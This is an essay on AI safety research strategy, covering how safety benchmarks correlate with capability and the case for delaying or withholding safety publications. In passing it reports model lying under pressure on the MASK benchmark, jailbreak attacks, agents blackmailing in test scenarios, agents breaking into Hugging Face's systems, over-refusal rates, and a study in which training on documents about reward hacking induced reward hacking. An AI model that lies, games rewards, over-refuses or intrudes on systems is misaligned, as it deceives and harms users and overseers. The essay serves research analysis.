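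### Verbal arguments and the problems scale will not fix

Ren and colleagues use their results to criticize the common practice of choosing research topics by reasoning from general ideas about advanced AI. For most areas, they present popular arguments on both sides and then report their measurements. On robustness to attacks, for example, some say that resisting attacks is separate from general ability, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer. Others say that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks, so the problem will disappear as AI becomes more capable.

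Neither argument distinguishes between kinds of attack, but the measured correlations differ sharply from one kind to another. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, have a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. For PGD, an attack that makes small calculated changes to an image, the correlation is −41.8%. The pattern is the same for language models, with a correlation of 81.5% for ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and −28.4% for GCG.

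This is good evidence that the popular arguments are too coarse, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict the correlations, because the team didn't collect any predictions in advance. They also skipped the arguments about weapons knowledge because its correlation was "obviously" negative, so in that case a verbal argument gave the right answer. They noticed that tests of moral knowledge tracked capability while tests of how models behave did not. Someone could try that rule on new benchmarks, though the team warned readers not to rely on it.

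They advise working on problems that will persist as models grow. They draw on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which get the most out of a fixed amount of computing power eventually lose to methods that can use more of it. If a safety property improves with scale, they would leave it to capabilities researchers. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that if AI systems start to speed up AI research, safety researchers may get little computing power, and that they shouldn't use it to make models generally smarter.

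This argument affects only the safety term in Christiano's formula for a project's net value. A project adds less safety if the problem was going to shrink anyway. Whether the project speeds up AI development, and by how much, is a separate question, and it may not speed it up at all.

Even for the safety term, researchers need more than a correlation. Models could become more honest with every generation and still not be honest enough by the time they are dangerous, and ranking them would not reveal this. Ren and colleagues also say their advice applies only if the benchmark captures the safety property.

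A high correlation can even result from successful safety research. According to the post, the ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that more capable models are automatically safer. If developers adopted such a technique, the relevant benchmarks would start to track capability, and anyone who saw only the correlation might conclude that those benchmarks had never measured safety.

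### A correlated benchmark is not a capability externality

Suppose a team trains a model to stop repeating misconceptions, and the model's TruthfulQA score rises by ten points while its scores on the 12 capability benchmarks stay the same. The project has no capability externality, even though TruthfulQA's capabilities correlation is 81.2%. That correlation means that more capable models tend to do better on the test. It comes from comparing finished models with each other, which cannot show how the safety work affected capability.

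Checking for a correlation can also miss capability advances. Measuring the correlation between morality scores and capability would not have revealed the faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket project.

Ren and colleagues mostly write about benchmarks, but they sometimes draw conclusions about research projects. They found that GPQA and a similar dataset track capability, and they say that many methods developed with such datasets tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". They may be right, but to show it they would need to test whether applying the methods makes a model more capable.

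The correlations may not show that capability causes the higher scores. A commenter on the post noted that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, so capability and benchmark scores could rise together for separate reasons. The commenter predicted that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers began removing weapons knowledge from new models. Researchers could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with extra safety training. One of the authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The author thought the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even for a single family of models.

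Figures in the paper's appendix support the commenter. For human-written jailbreak prompts, the correlation is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. For GCG, it is −61.5% and −28.4%. The two groups come from the same model families, so fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference.

In a small group, a single model can make the correlation disappear. Adding a sixth model that is more capable than the five in the earlier example but comes last on safety lowers the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.03.

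### Holding the model fixed

A more direct test follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure a method's effect on both safety and capability, by comparing the same model's scores before and after the method is applied. If the method improves both, the trend across models serves as a baseline. Suppose models that score 1 point higher on capability usually score 5 points higher on safety. A method that adds 1 point of capability and 10 points of safety then adds 5 more points of safety than the trend predicts. This is differential progress, even if the benchmark tracks capability closely. The test also measures the externality, which here is the 1-point gain in capability.

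Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, makes the more general point that a benchmark can be useful for detecting the effect of an intervention even if it is a poor measure of a broad ability.

Ren and colleagues object that researchers don't stick to such norms. Early work on whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work gradually moved to metrics that didn't. They expect the same to happen whenever a benchmark becomes popular, because making the model more capable is an easy way to raise the score. They would rather design benchmarks that control for capability automatically, as RMS calibration error does. But they also mention one field, anomaly detection, where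 the norm has lasted.

With one example on each side, it is hard to say how often the norm breaks down. The objection also applies mainly to leaderboards, where many groups compete for the highest score. A team that wants to know whether its own method has side effects can hold its model fixed regardless of what other groups do, and a funder could make this a condition of a grant.

Their recommendations apply to benchmarks on which researchers try to improve scores. They ask people publishing new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capabilities, and to look for safety properties that don't track capability. They ask developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, and to recheck old benchmarks as training techniques change. In the post, they exempt diagnostic benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold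 of capability.

### MASK and the difference between honesty and accuracy

In line with Hendrycks's analysis of truthfulness, the post suggested replacing tests of truthfulness with tests of honesty or calibration alone. Several of the same researchers then built a test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what is true, what a model believes and what it states. A model is accurate when its beliefs match what is true. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to believe the statement. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore inaccurate but honest, though TruthfulQA would still mark it down.

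"Belief" has a practical meaning here. It is the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is putting pressure on it. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts it also answers two indirect questions.
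3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including asking for invented statistics, asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and giving it a chance to stand by an earlier lie. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies.

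Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested 30 models. The main text lists results for ten of them, whose share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with Spearman correlations of 87.3% between compute and accuracy and −59.9% between compute and honesty. People who checked a sample of 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

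The paper also measures how much different methods change the same model's honesty score. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Training the models' internal representations to be closer to those they have when told to be honest added 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the underlying model more capable. The training does change them, so a team would have to run capability tests before and after.

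Some of the negative correlation with honesty may come from the scoring rule. The paper reports that larger models give consistent beliefs more often, and a model can lie only about things it has a belief about. A hypothetical small model that has beliefs on 40% of the examples and lies on half of those would lie on 20% of all examples, for an honesty score of 80%. A large model that has beliefs on 90% of the examples and lies on a third of those would score 70%, although it is less likely to lie when it has a belief. The problem also occurs in practice. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a study in which AI agents trained versions of a base model, the untrained base model did well on MASK because it seldom answered coherently.

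A fairer comparison would count only the examples on which a model has a consistent belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues do this in another analysis of whether models that value honesty more also lie less.

### When a strong negative correlation misleads

WMDP has a similar problem. Its questions test knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a higher safety score by answering fewer of them correctly. This score has a −87.5% correlation with general capability, so it tracks capability about as closely as ETHICS does, except that more capable models tend to score lower.

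A developer can't raise the score on such a benchmark by making the model more capable, so Ren and colleagues say that these benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing. But a developer can raise the score by making the model less capable. To show that it had removed dangerous knowledge and little else, a team would also have to report ordinary capability scores.

Tests of refusal have the same weakness. In *RSI Arena*, the model with the lowest risk on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, also refused 22.8% of harmless requests, while NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned model refused 2.4%. A benchmark that doesn't track capability may be measuring caution or incoherence, so a low correlation doesn't prove the benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

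### Results from newer models

The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models came from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5, and GPT-4o, which the team added in an appendix, scored clearly above all of them. The team expected the correlations to change. TruthfulQA had tracked scale less closely when models were weaker, and they thought sycophancy might also come to track scale more closely as models improved.

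In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues come closest to repeating the exercise. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), and measured capability with a combination of MMLU and GPQA. They describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

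In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, models read records of what an agent did and classify each record as safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model recognises as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. When they had tested just nine models, this second correlation was 0.85, so R-Judge would have looked like a capability test by either measure.

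R-Judge's official metric, F1, rewards finding unsafe records and avoiding false alarms, but a model that answers "unsafe" every time still scores 0.690 because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested on this benchmark, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

They later collected capability scores and two more safety measures for 41 models. Among models from the same developer, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores often differed in safety if they came from different developers. Each developer contributed only a few models, but we would expect this pattern if training choices matter a lot, which is a reason to take the commenter's objection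 seriously.

Wang and colleagues also show how to adjust for capability after testing. They rank the models on two safety tests, remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts, and correlate what is left. After this adjustment, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, though the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Some agreement was likely because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the kind of knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure doesn't explain the correlation.

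*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents take harmful actions. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, using LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots, as the capability measure. Ren and colleagues had analysed the same ranking, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation with general capability. MASK and PropensityBench both test behaviour, and neither score rises much with capability, so the distinction between knowledge and behaviour has been a better guide to which benchmarks track capability than its inventors expected.

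*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, gives mixed support to the 2024 paper. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept rank models alike. Capability tests of different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated about as strongly as tests of the same concept, so it is reasonable to summarise them with a single score. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, much as the earlier BBQ result would suggest. BBQ is still often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so the 2024 warning has had limited effect.

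But Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. A team that picks a benchmark because it doesn't track capability can't assume the benchmark measures the same thing as others with the same label.

Newer models also create a problem by scoring near the maximum on some safety tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of the leaderboard's four tests of refusing harmful requests, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, their order depends on a handful of questions, so a rank correlation means little.

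The fourth test, HarmBench, still separated the models, but Stewart and colleagues found that a single "refusal" ability didn't explain the results. When they predicted which items each model would pass, a statistical model that treated direct requests, requests hidden in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text as three separate abilities had an error of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability version. The GCG correlation of −28.4% also comes from HarmBench, and it ranges from −14.1% for biological and chemical requests to −35.5% for misinformation.

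### Research areas without a benchmark

Ren and colleagues' 2024 study left out transparency, anomaly detection, trojans and other areas that had no well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks and his co-author recommended anomaly detection and trojans, among other areas, for their low externalities, so the study has no figures for some of the work that the strict rule most favours.

Existing benchmarks also cover some kinds of behaviour thinly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed, or 68%, test a single exchange with a model. However strongly or weakly their scores correlate with general capability, these single-exchange benchmarks would miss problems that appear only over a long task or conversation.

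A team working in one of these areas can still measure the externality by running capability tests on its model before and after applying a method, but it would have to argue for the safety gain without a benchmark score.

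## Doing the research but delaying or restricting its publication

A team that has measured its method's side effects can release the method late, in part, or only to some people. The team can still use any capability gain itself, so restricting release reduces risk only if the team would use that gain more carefully than the people it withholds the method from.

### Four ways to hold back a result

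With a fixed delay, researchers withhold a result from outsiders for a set time, such as six months. The delay is meant to give other people time to prepare, for example by repairing a security flaw, before competitors or attackers can use the result. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the delay only postpones the harm.

In a staged release, a developer releases weaker versions first or gives access to one group of users at a time. This guards against a large, irreversible mistake, because the developer can see what people do with the smaller version before releasing the larger one. Staged release suits trained models, which come in different sizes, better than training techniques, which usually have no weaker version.

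A team can also share the full result only with chosen groups, typically safety researchers it trusts. This should let them use the result for safety while keeping it from people who would build it into more capable models. However, the result may leak, and the team can only choose people it knows about.

The fourth form is to publish a finding but withhold the method or code, which makes copying slower and more expensive. A team might report that a cheap change to training removes a model's refusals, so that developers stop relying on those refusals, without describing the change. Other researchers then can't check the claim, and they learn from the announcement that such a change exists.

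### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal parts to work out what algorithms it has learned. It might let people check whether a model is deceiving them, but it might also show engineers how to build a better model. Some safety researchers worried that H3, a new design for language models, was a capability advance that came from interpretability research. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, that worry helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post in which two researchers set out the arguments and collected other people's opinions.

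One argument for publishing is that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they can't see. Newcomers are rarely in the private groups that share drafts. Publications also help researchers get jobs and grants, and they attract others to the field. Researchers check their work more carefully when they know strangers will read it.

The case against publishing is that the work could improve capabilities in three ways. First, an insight might directly make networks better, though the two researchers knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had done so. Second, it might inspire capability work, as when two capability papers cited Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, as a core motivation. Third, better tools might let engineers test changes faster. The two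 researchers thought the total effect had been small so far, although *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with numerous improvements. The researchers also expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities about as fast as it became useful for safety. If so, the small effect so far might only show that the tools were still weak.

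They conclude that no general answer exists, and that the decision should depend mainly on how far the work advances alignment compared with capabilities. They say risky work should go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and low-risk work to everyone. They also describe two options between a private draft and a conference paper, which are posting on an alignment forum and releasing a public preprint.

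Their criteria sort work by type. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change how people design and train networks. Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less, and another example of a known phenomenon carries very little. A researcher who is unsure should ask someone senior. Two of their observations favour caution: nobody can take back a publication, and a few findings have most of the impact. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore little evidence that publishing a major one will be harmless too.

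The researchers they consulted disagreed widely:

- One would publish almost all of it, and suspected that objections came more from moral rules than from estimates of impact.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those.
- Neel Nanda wanted a large, open field that includes academics, and thought that worrying about indirect effects on capabilities was paralysing. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models.
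- Another contributor thought the field had done no harm only because it understood so little. Real success, in his view, would mean being able to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that much insight would probably bring massive capability gains. He wanted confidentiality agreements and vetting in place before then.
- Nate Soares would ideally have a large community share its work freely among its members, keep it from everyone else, and promise not to use it for capabilities.

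Nanda and Casper also argued that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. This argument challenges the whole policy of restricting publication and comes close to the strict rule. It is persuasive for research that is valuable mainly because many others build on it, as most interpretability research is, but less so when only a few people need the answer, such as when a company wants to know whether its own safeguard works.

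In the comments under the post, one person argued that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, publishing interpretability research helps safety more than capabilities, unless it is unusually useful for capabilities. Another guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10% and the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. Someone replied that the same norms would also slow interpretability and would probably do more harm than good. Nobody offered a calculation for either guess.

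The other disagreement is about how interpretability will make progress. The blogger 1a3orn, in a passage quoted in the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, argues that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine one big theoretical insight. If progress depends instead on good software tools, those tools need thousands of users to find faults and make small improvements, as happened with cars and machine learning libraries. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner over five years in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. James Payor, who favours sharing insights only with trusted groups, objected that people can build a system out of well-understood parts without understanding the whole.

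### How long a delay holds back each group

A delay achieves little if other people would soon have found the result anyway. Suppose a group that lacks the result rediscovers it at a constant rate, after τ months on average. The chance that it still lacks the result after t months is e^(−t/τ). If the team publishes after T months, the group gets the result at publication or at rediscovery, whichever comes first. Compared with immediate publication, its average delay is:

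∫₀ᵀ e^(−t/τ) dt = τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

For illustration, let τ be 3 months for capability teams at large companies and 24 months for safety researchers outside them. The outsiders are slower because they have fewer people, less computing power and worse access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on access, reporting that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

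| Months withheld | Average delay for capability teams (τ = 3) | Average delay for outside safety researchers (τ = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 months | 1.0 months |
| 6 | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 12 | 2.9 months | 9.4 months |
| 24 | 3.0 months | 15.2 months |

Delaying publication most hinders whichever group is slower to rediscover the result, which here is the outside safety group the team wanted to help. A longer delay makes this imbalance worse. After six months, there is a 14% chance that a capability team still lacks the result, compared with a 78% chance for an outside safety group.

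A delay can still be worthwhile if the result is dangerous enough. Let r be the harm from capability teams having it for a month, divided by the good from outside safety researchers having it for a month. A six-month delay does more good than harm if r is above about 2, and a 24-month delay does if r is above 5. The best delay, T months, ends when another month would do as much harm as good, so that r × e^(−T/3) = e^(−T/24), or T ≈ 3.4 × ln(r). That gives 2.4 months if r is 2 and 7.9 months if r is 10. If r is 1 or less, it is best to publish at once.

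Sharing the work privately with the outside safety researchers would eliminate their delay while still delaying capability teams by 2.6 months. This is a strong reason to share selectively rather than impose a plain embargo, as long as the recipients keep the work secret. Publishing the finding without the method may slow capability teams less than it seems to. If the announcement halves their τ because they now know where to look, withholding the method for six months delays them by only 1.5 months.

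The table also assumes that neither group publishes its rediscoveries. If the first group to rediscover the result publishes it, both groups get it on the same day, and a six-month delay sets each of them back 2.4 months on average. Embargoes therefore set outsiders back most when the big companies have stopped publishing.

AI systems that write code and run experiments shorten τ for anyone who can use them. If capability teams and outsiders both work three times faster, τ falls to 1 month for capability teams and 8 months for outsiders. A six-month embargo then sets capability teams back 1.0 month and outsiders 4.2 months, so r has to be above 4.2 to justify it. A company could restore the old balance by cutting the embargo to two months, but it would have to revise any rule that sets the length in calendar months.

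Unequal access to the best models would widen the gap further. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release the model to the public yet, and that the government approved customers one at a time during a preview. Researchers who hadn't been approved had to wait. Cheap public AI research assistants could narrow the gap if they help a group of three people more than a laboratory of a thousand.

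### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held back

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published a paper on the work and a small version of the model, then larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it explained that it was withholding the full model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It also presented the decision as an experiment in how the field might handle such releases.

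By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and we can't tell which from this case. The case does give one rough data point on how long withholding a model delays its replication. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version of the full-size model in August, about six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

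Anthropic's motive for holding back an early assistant was closer to the concern about capability externalities. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, by which time OpenAI had launched ChatGPT (November 2022). Anthropic withheld the product but published research on how to train such assistants, so the delay mainly deprived competitors of a demonstration of what the method could do. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, which makes a commercial motive less likely.

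Google DeepMind, by contrast, reportedly restricted publication to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* specifies that the embargo covered content the company considered strategic, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers couldn't publish some papers at all, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. All these accounts, including the description of the company's aim, go back to the Financial Times report, which relied on seven current and former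 DeepMind scientists.

An embargo with a commercial motive can still slow the spread of capabilities. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they couldn't imagine the company now publishing the paper on the transformer, the Google design behind most current language models.

A company trying to slow capabilities would withhold methods that strengthen models but publish evidence that its models fail, perhaps after repairing any flaw that attackers could exploit. A company protecting its business would have reason to withhold both. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither decision fits a policy of limiting capability gains.

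OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that the company had become more guarded about publishing findings on economic harm from AI, and that at least two members of its economics team had left, partly in frustration. Such findings would not help anyone train a stronger model. A rule that lets a company withhold research for safety reasons therefore needs someone to check those reasons.

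Companies also have safety reasons to publish. In the recruitment post *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Google DeepMind's safety team says that developing safeguards lets Google discuss them in public, which can help establish norms and policies for other developers.

### Rules for outside evaluators in 2026

Much of the argument over publication in 2026 has been about outsiders who test models or review a company's safety work. They see confidential material, and the company has an interest in what they write. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over these outsiders' reports because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies had said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled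 their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic then announced three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
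|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, is at the first level. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is at the third, though Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models from METR's staff. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

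That right partly addresses the problem of mixed motives, because someone who has read the withheld passage can say whether the stated reason fits it. METR did something similar before the new arrangement. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on a Claude model and discussed the public version's redactions. METR also restricts information internally, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only some of its staff may see.

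Outside review is also limited because companies choose their evaluators, who know they could lose access. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published a report, from which OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The two organizations stood by their findings and said that, apart from those redactions, their edits in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Reuters reported that they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

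### Keeping new threat models out of training data

The two researchers who wrote about interpretability also worried that future AI models might read published safety research, including threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause harm. If AI models learn from a threat model to behave as it describes, publishing it could increase the danger even if no human misuses it.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task properly. The team trained models of five sizes on artificial documents stating either that Claude often does this or that it never does. The documents made general claims without demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking compared with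 the baseline, while the second set reduced it.

The experiment was close to a worst case. The larger set of documents had 150 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Most of the effect had appeared after 59 million tokens, equivalent to about 22,000 forum posts of 2,000 words each, all on one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's usual later training, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, reduced the increase to within the margin of error. The results don't show that a single public post would change a model noticeably.

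The most cautious response would be to keep all discussion of new threat models off the public internet and share them only with the people best placed to act. Researchers outside the main laboratories would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously, and would take a long time to rediscover the rest. The leading groups would also lose the corrections and ideas that come from public discussion.

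A narrower policy would keep a threat model private if nobody has discussed it publicly and it is either hard to think of without special knowledge or unusually terrible, and would leave everything else public. Companies keep collecting text for new models, so a fixed delay wouldn't help much unless developers used the time to train against the behaviour the threat model describes. Developers could also filter such documents out of their training data, though some would probably get through. A forum could show sensitive posts only to logged-in users, which would block many automated collectors of web text but still let any researcher with an account read the posts.

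## Keeping results private unless there is a reason to release them

Under nondisclosure by default, a laboratory keeps its results private except for those it chooses to release, whereas a laboratory that restricts publication releases everything except the results it chooses to hold back. The two policies differ most over results that nobody finds time to assess, which stay private under nondisclosure by default and become public under restricted publication.

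The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, announced the best-known policy of this kind in 2018. Soares (2018), who led MIRI, explained that most results would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result because it expected publication to help safety in some specific way. Unlike an embargo, the policy set no date by which a private result had to come out.

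The policy covered an unusual kind of research. MIRI was mostly trying to improve the concepts people use to think about AI, which it called "deconfusion". Soares gave infinity as an example. At ten he talked nonsense about it, as did the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he could think about it clearly because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI wanted to develop concepts that would let people think as clearly about ideas such as "optimization" and "alignment".

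In 2017 MIRI also began a programme of software experiments, which became the main work it kept private. It was looking for new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted systems that people could understand from the start. Soares didn't expect the results to be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. A team working on such ideas has no trained model to test before and after a change, so it can't measure a capability externality the way Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

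### MIRI's reasons

Soares thought that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Because an idea about alignment might lead to a capability gain, many of them avoided new ideas until they had considered the consequences, which they rarely had time to do. MIRI tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a long approval process and everyone's support. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and having wider-ranging discussions. Soares argued that people who look only for ideas that are safe to share with everybody ignore many ideas that are only probably safe, and that the most important ones may be among them. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues and assess its dangers before releasing it more widely.

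The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and the retreats were unusual in other ways besides secrecy. MIRI (2020) later suggested that much of the energy of small research retreats comes from their novelty and short length, though it suspected that other causes contributed. A better test would compare open and closed retreats of the same length.

Another reason was that early insights seemed to help outsiders very little. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Other scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense the ideas into a few equations. Soares's modern example was MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Machine learning researchers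 didn't use the method, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had done the work. Writing for outsiders also took time that MIRI's researchers could spend on the next idea.

This reason, saving the time it takes to explain ideas, is hard to reconcile with the fear of helping capabilities research. An insight too rough to help a sympathetic reader is probably also too rough to help someone building a stronger model. Soares answered that the danger might appear five or ten years later, after other people had developed the idea. MIRI could therefore save time early on by not explaining its ideas, but the danger would mostly come later, from ideas clear enough for others to build on. Those ideas are also the most useful to other safety researchers.

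### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate why MIRI couldn't simply publish its safe ideas and hide the dangerous ones.

In interval arithmetic, a program calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number lies between 2 and 3, for example, the program might report that its square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74, rounding outward so that the true answer can't fall outside the bounds. This guards against hidden rounding errors but doesn't make the calculation faster. Inventing interval arithmetic today would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible, so that people building AI would adopt them.

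Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it can't classify a photograph by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might eventually give capabilities researchers new directions to explore. Soares thought that in that case it would be much less clear whether wide publication did any good.

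He believed MIRI should be cautious, and might have to delay release for a very long time, because it could not reliably tell the two kinds apart in advance. His two examples make this plausible, but he chose them with hindsight, so they can't show how often a safety insight turns out like probability theory. Whether researchers can foresee such effects is an empirical question.

The argument also depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities. Publishing them would then be less risky. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. By this reasoning, an organisation that now expects AGI within a few years has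 less reason to withhold theory that would take a long time to affect capabilities, though it still has reason to withhold a technique that would immediately make current models stronger.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares named five disadvantages of the policy:

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge whether they were suitable, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
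2. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
3. It would get fewer scientific ideas and less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outsiders.
4. It would find it harder to raise money, because donors could see less of its work.
5. Keeping research private would bring social costs and administrative work.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI hoped to reduce the first by meeting programmers in person at internships, summer fellowships and four-and-a-half-day workshops. He was not very worried about the second because he thought outsiders gained little from MIRI's early ideas anyway. He expected the other three to remain almost undiminished. On balance, he thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

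These drawbacks are why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it needed money less urgently and no longer saw outreach as its particular strength. The same secrecy would do more harm to a young organisation that still has to find donors and recruits.

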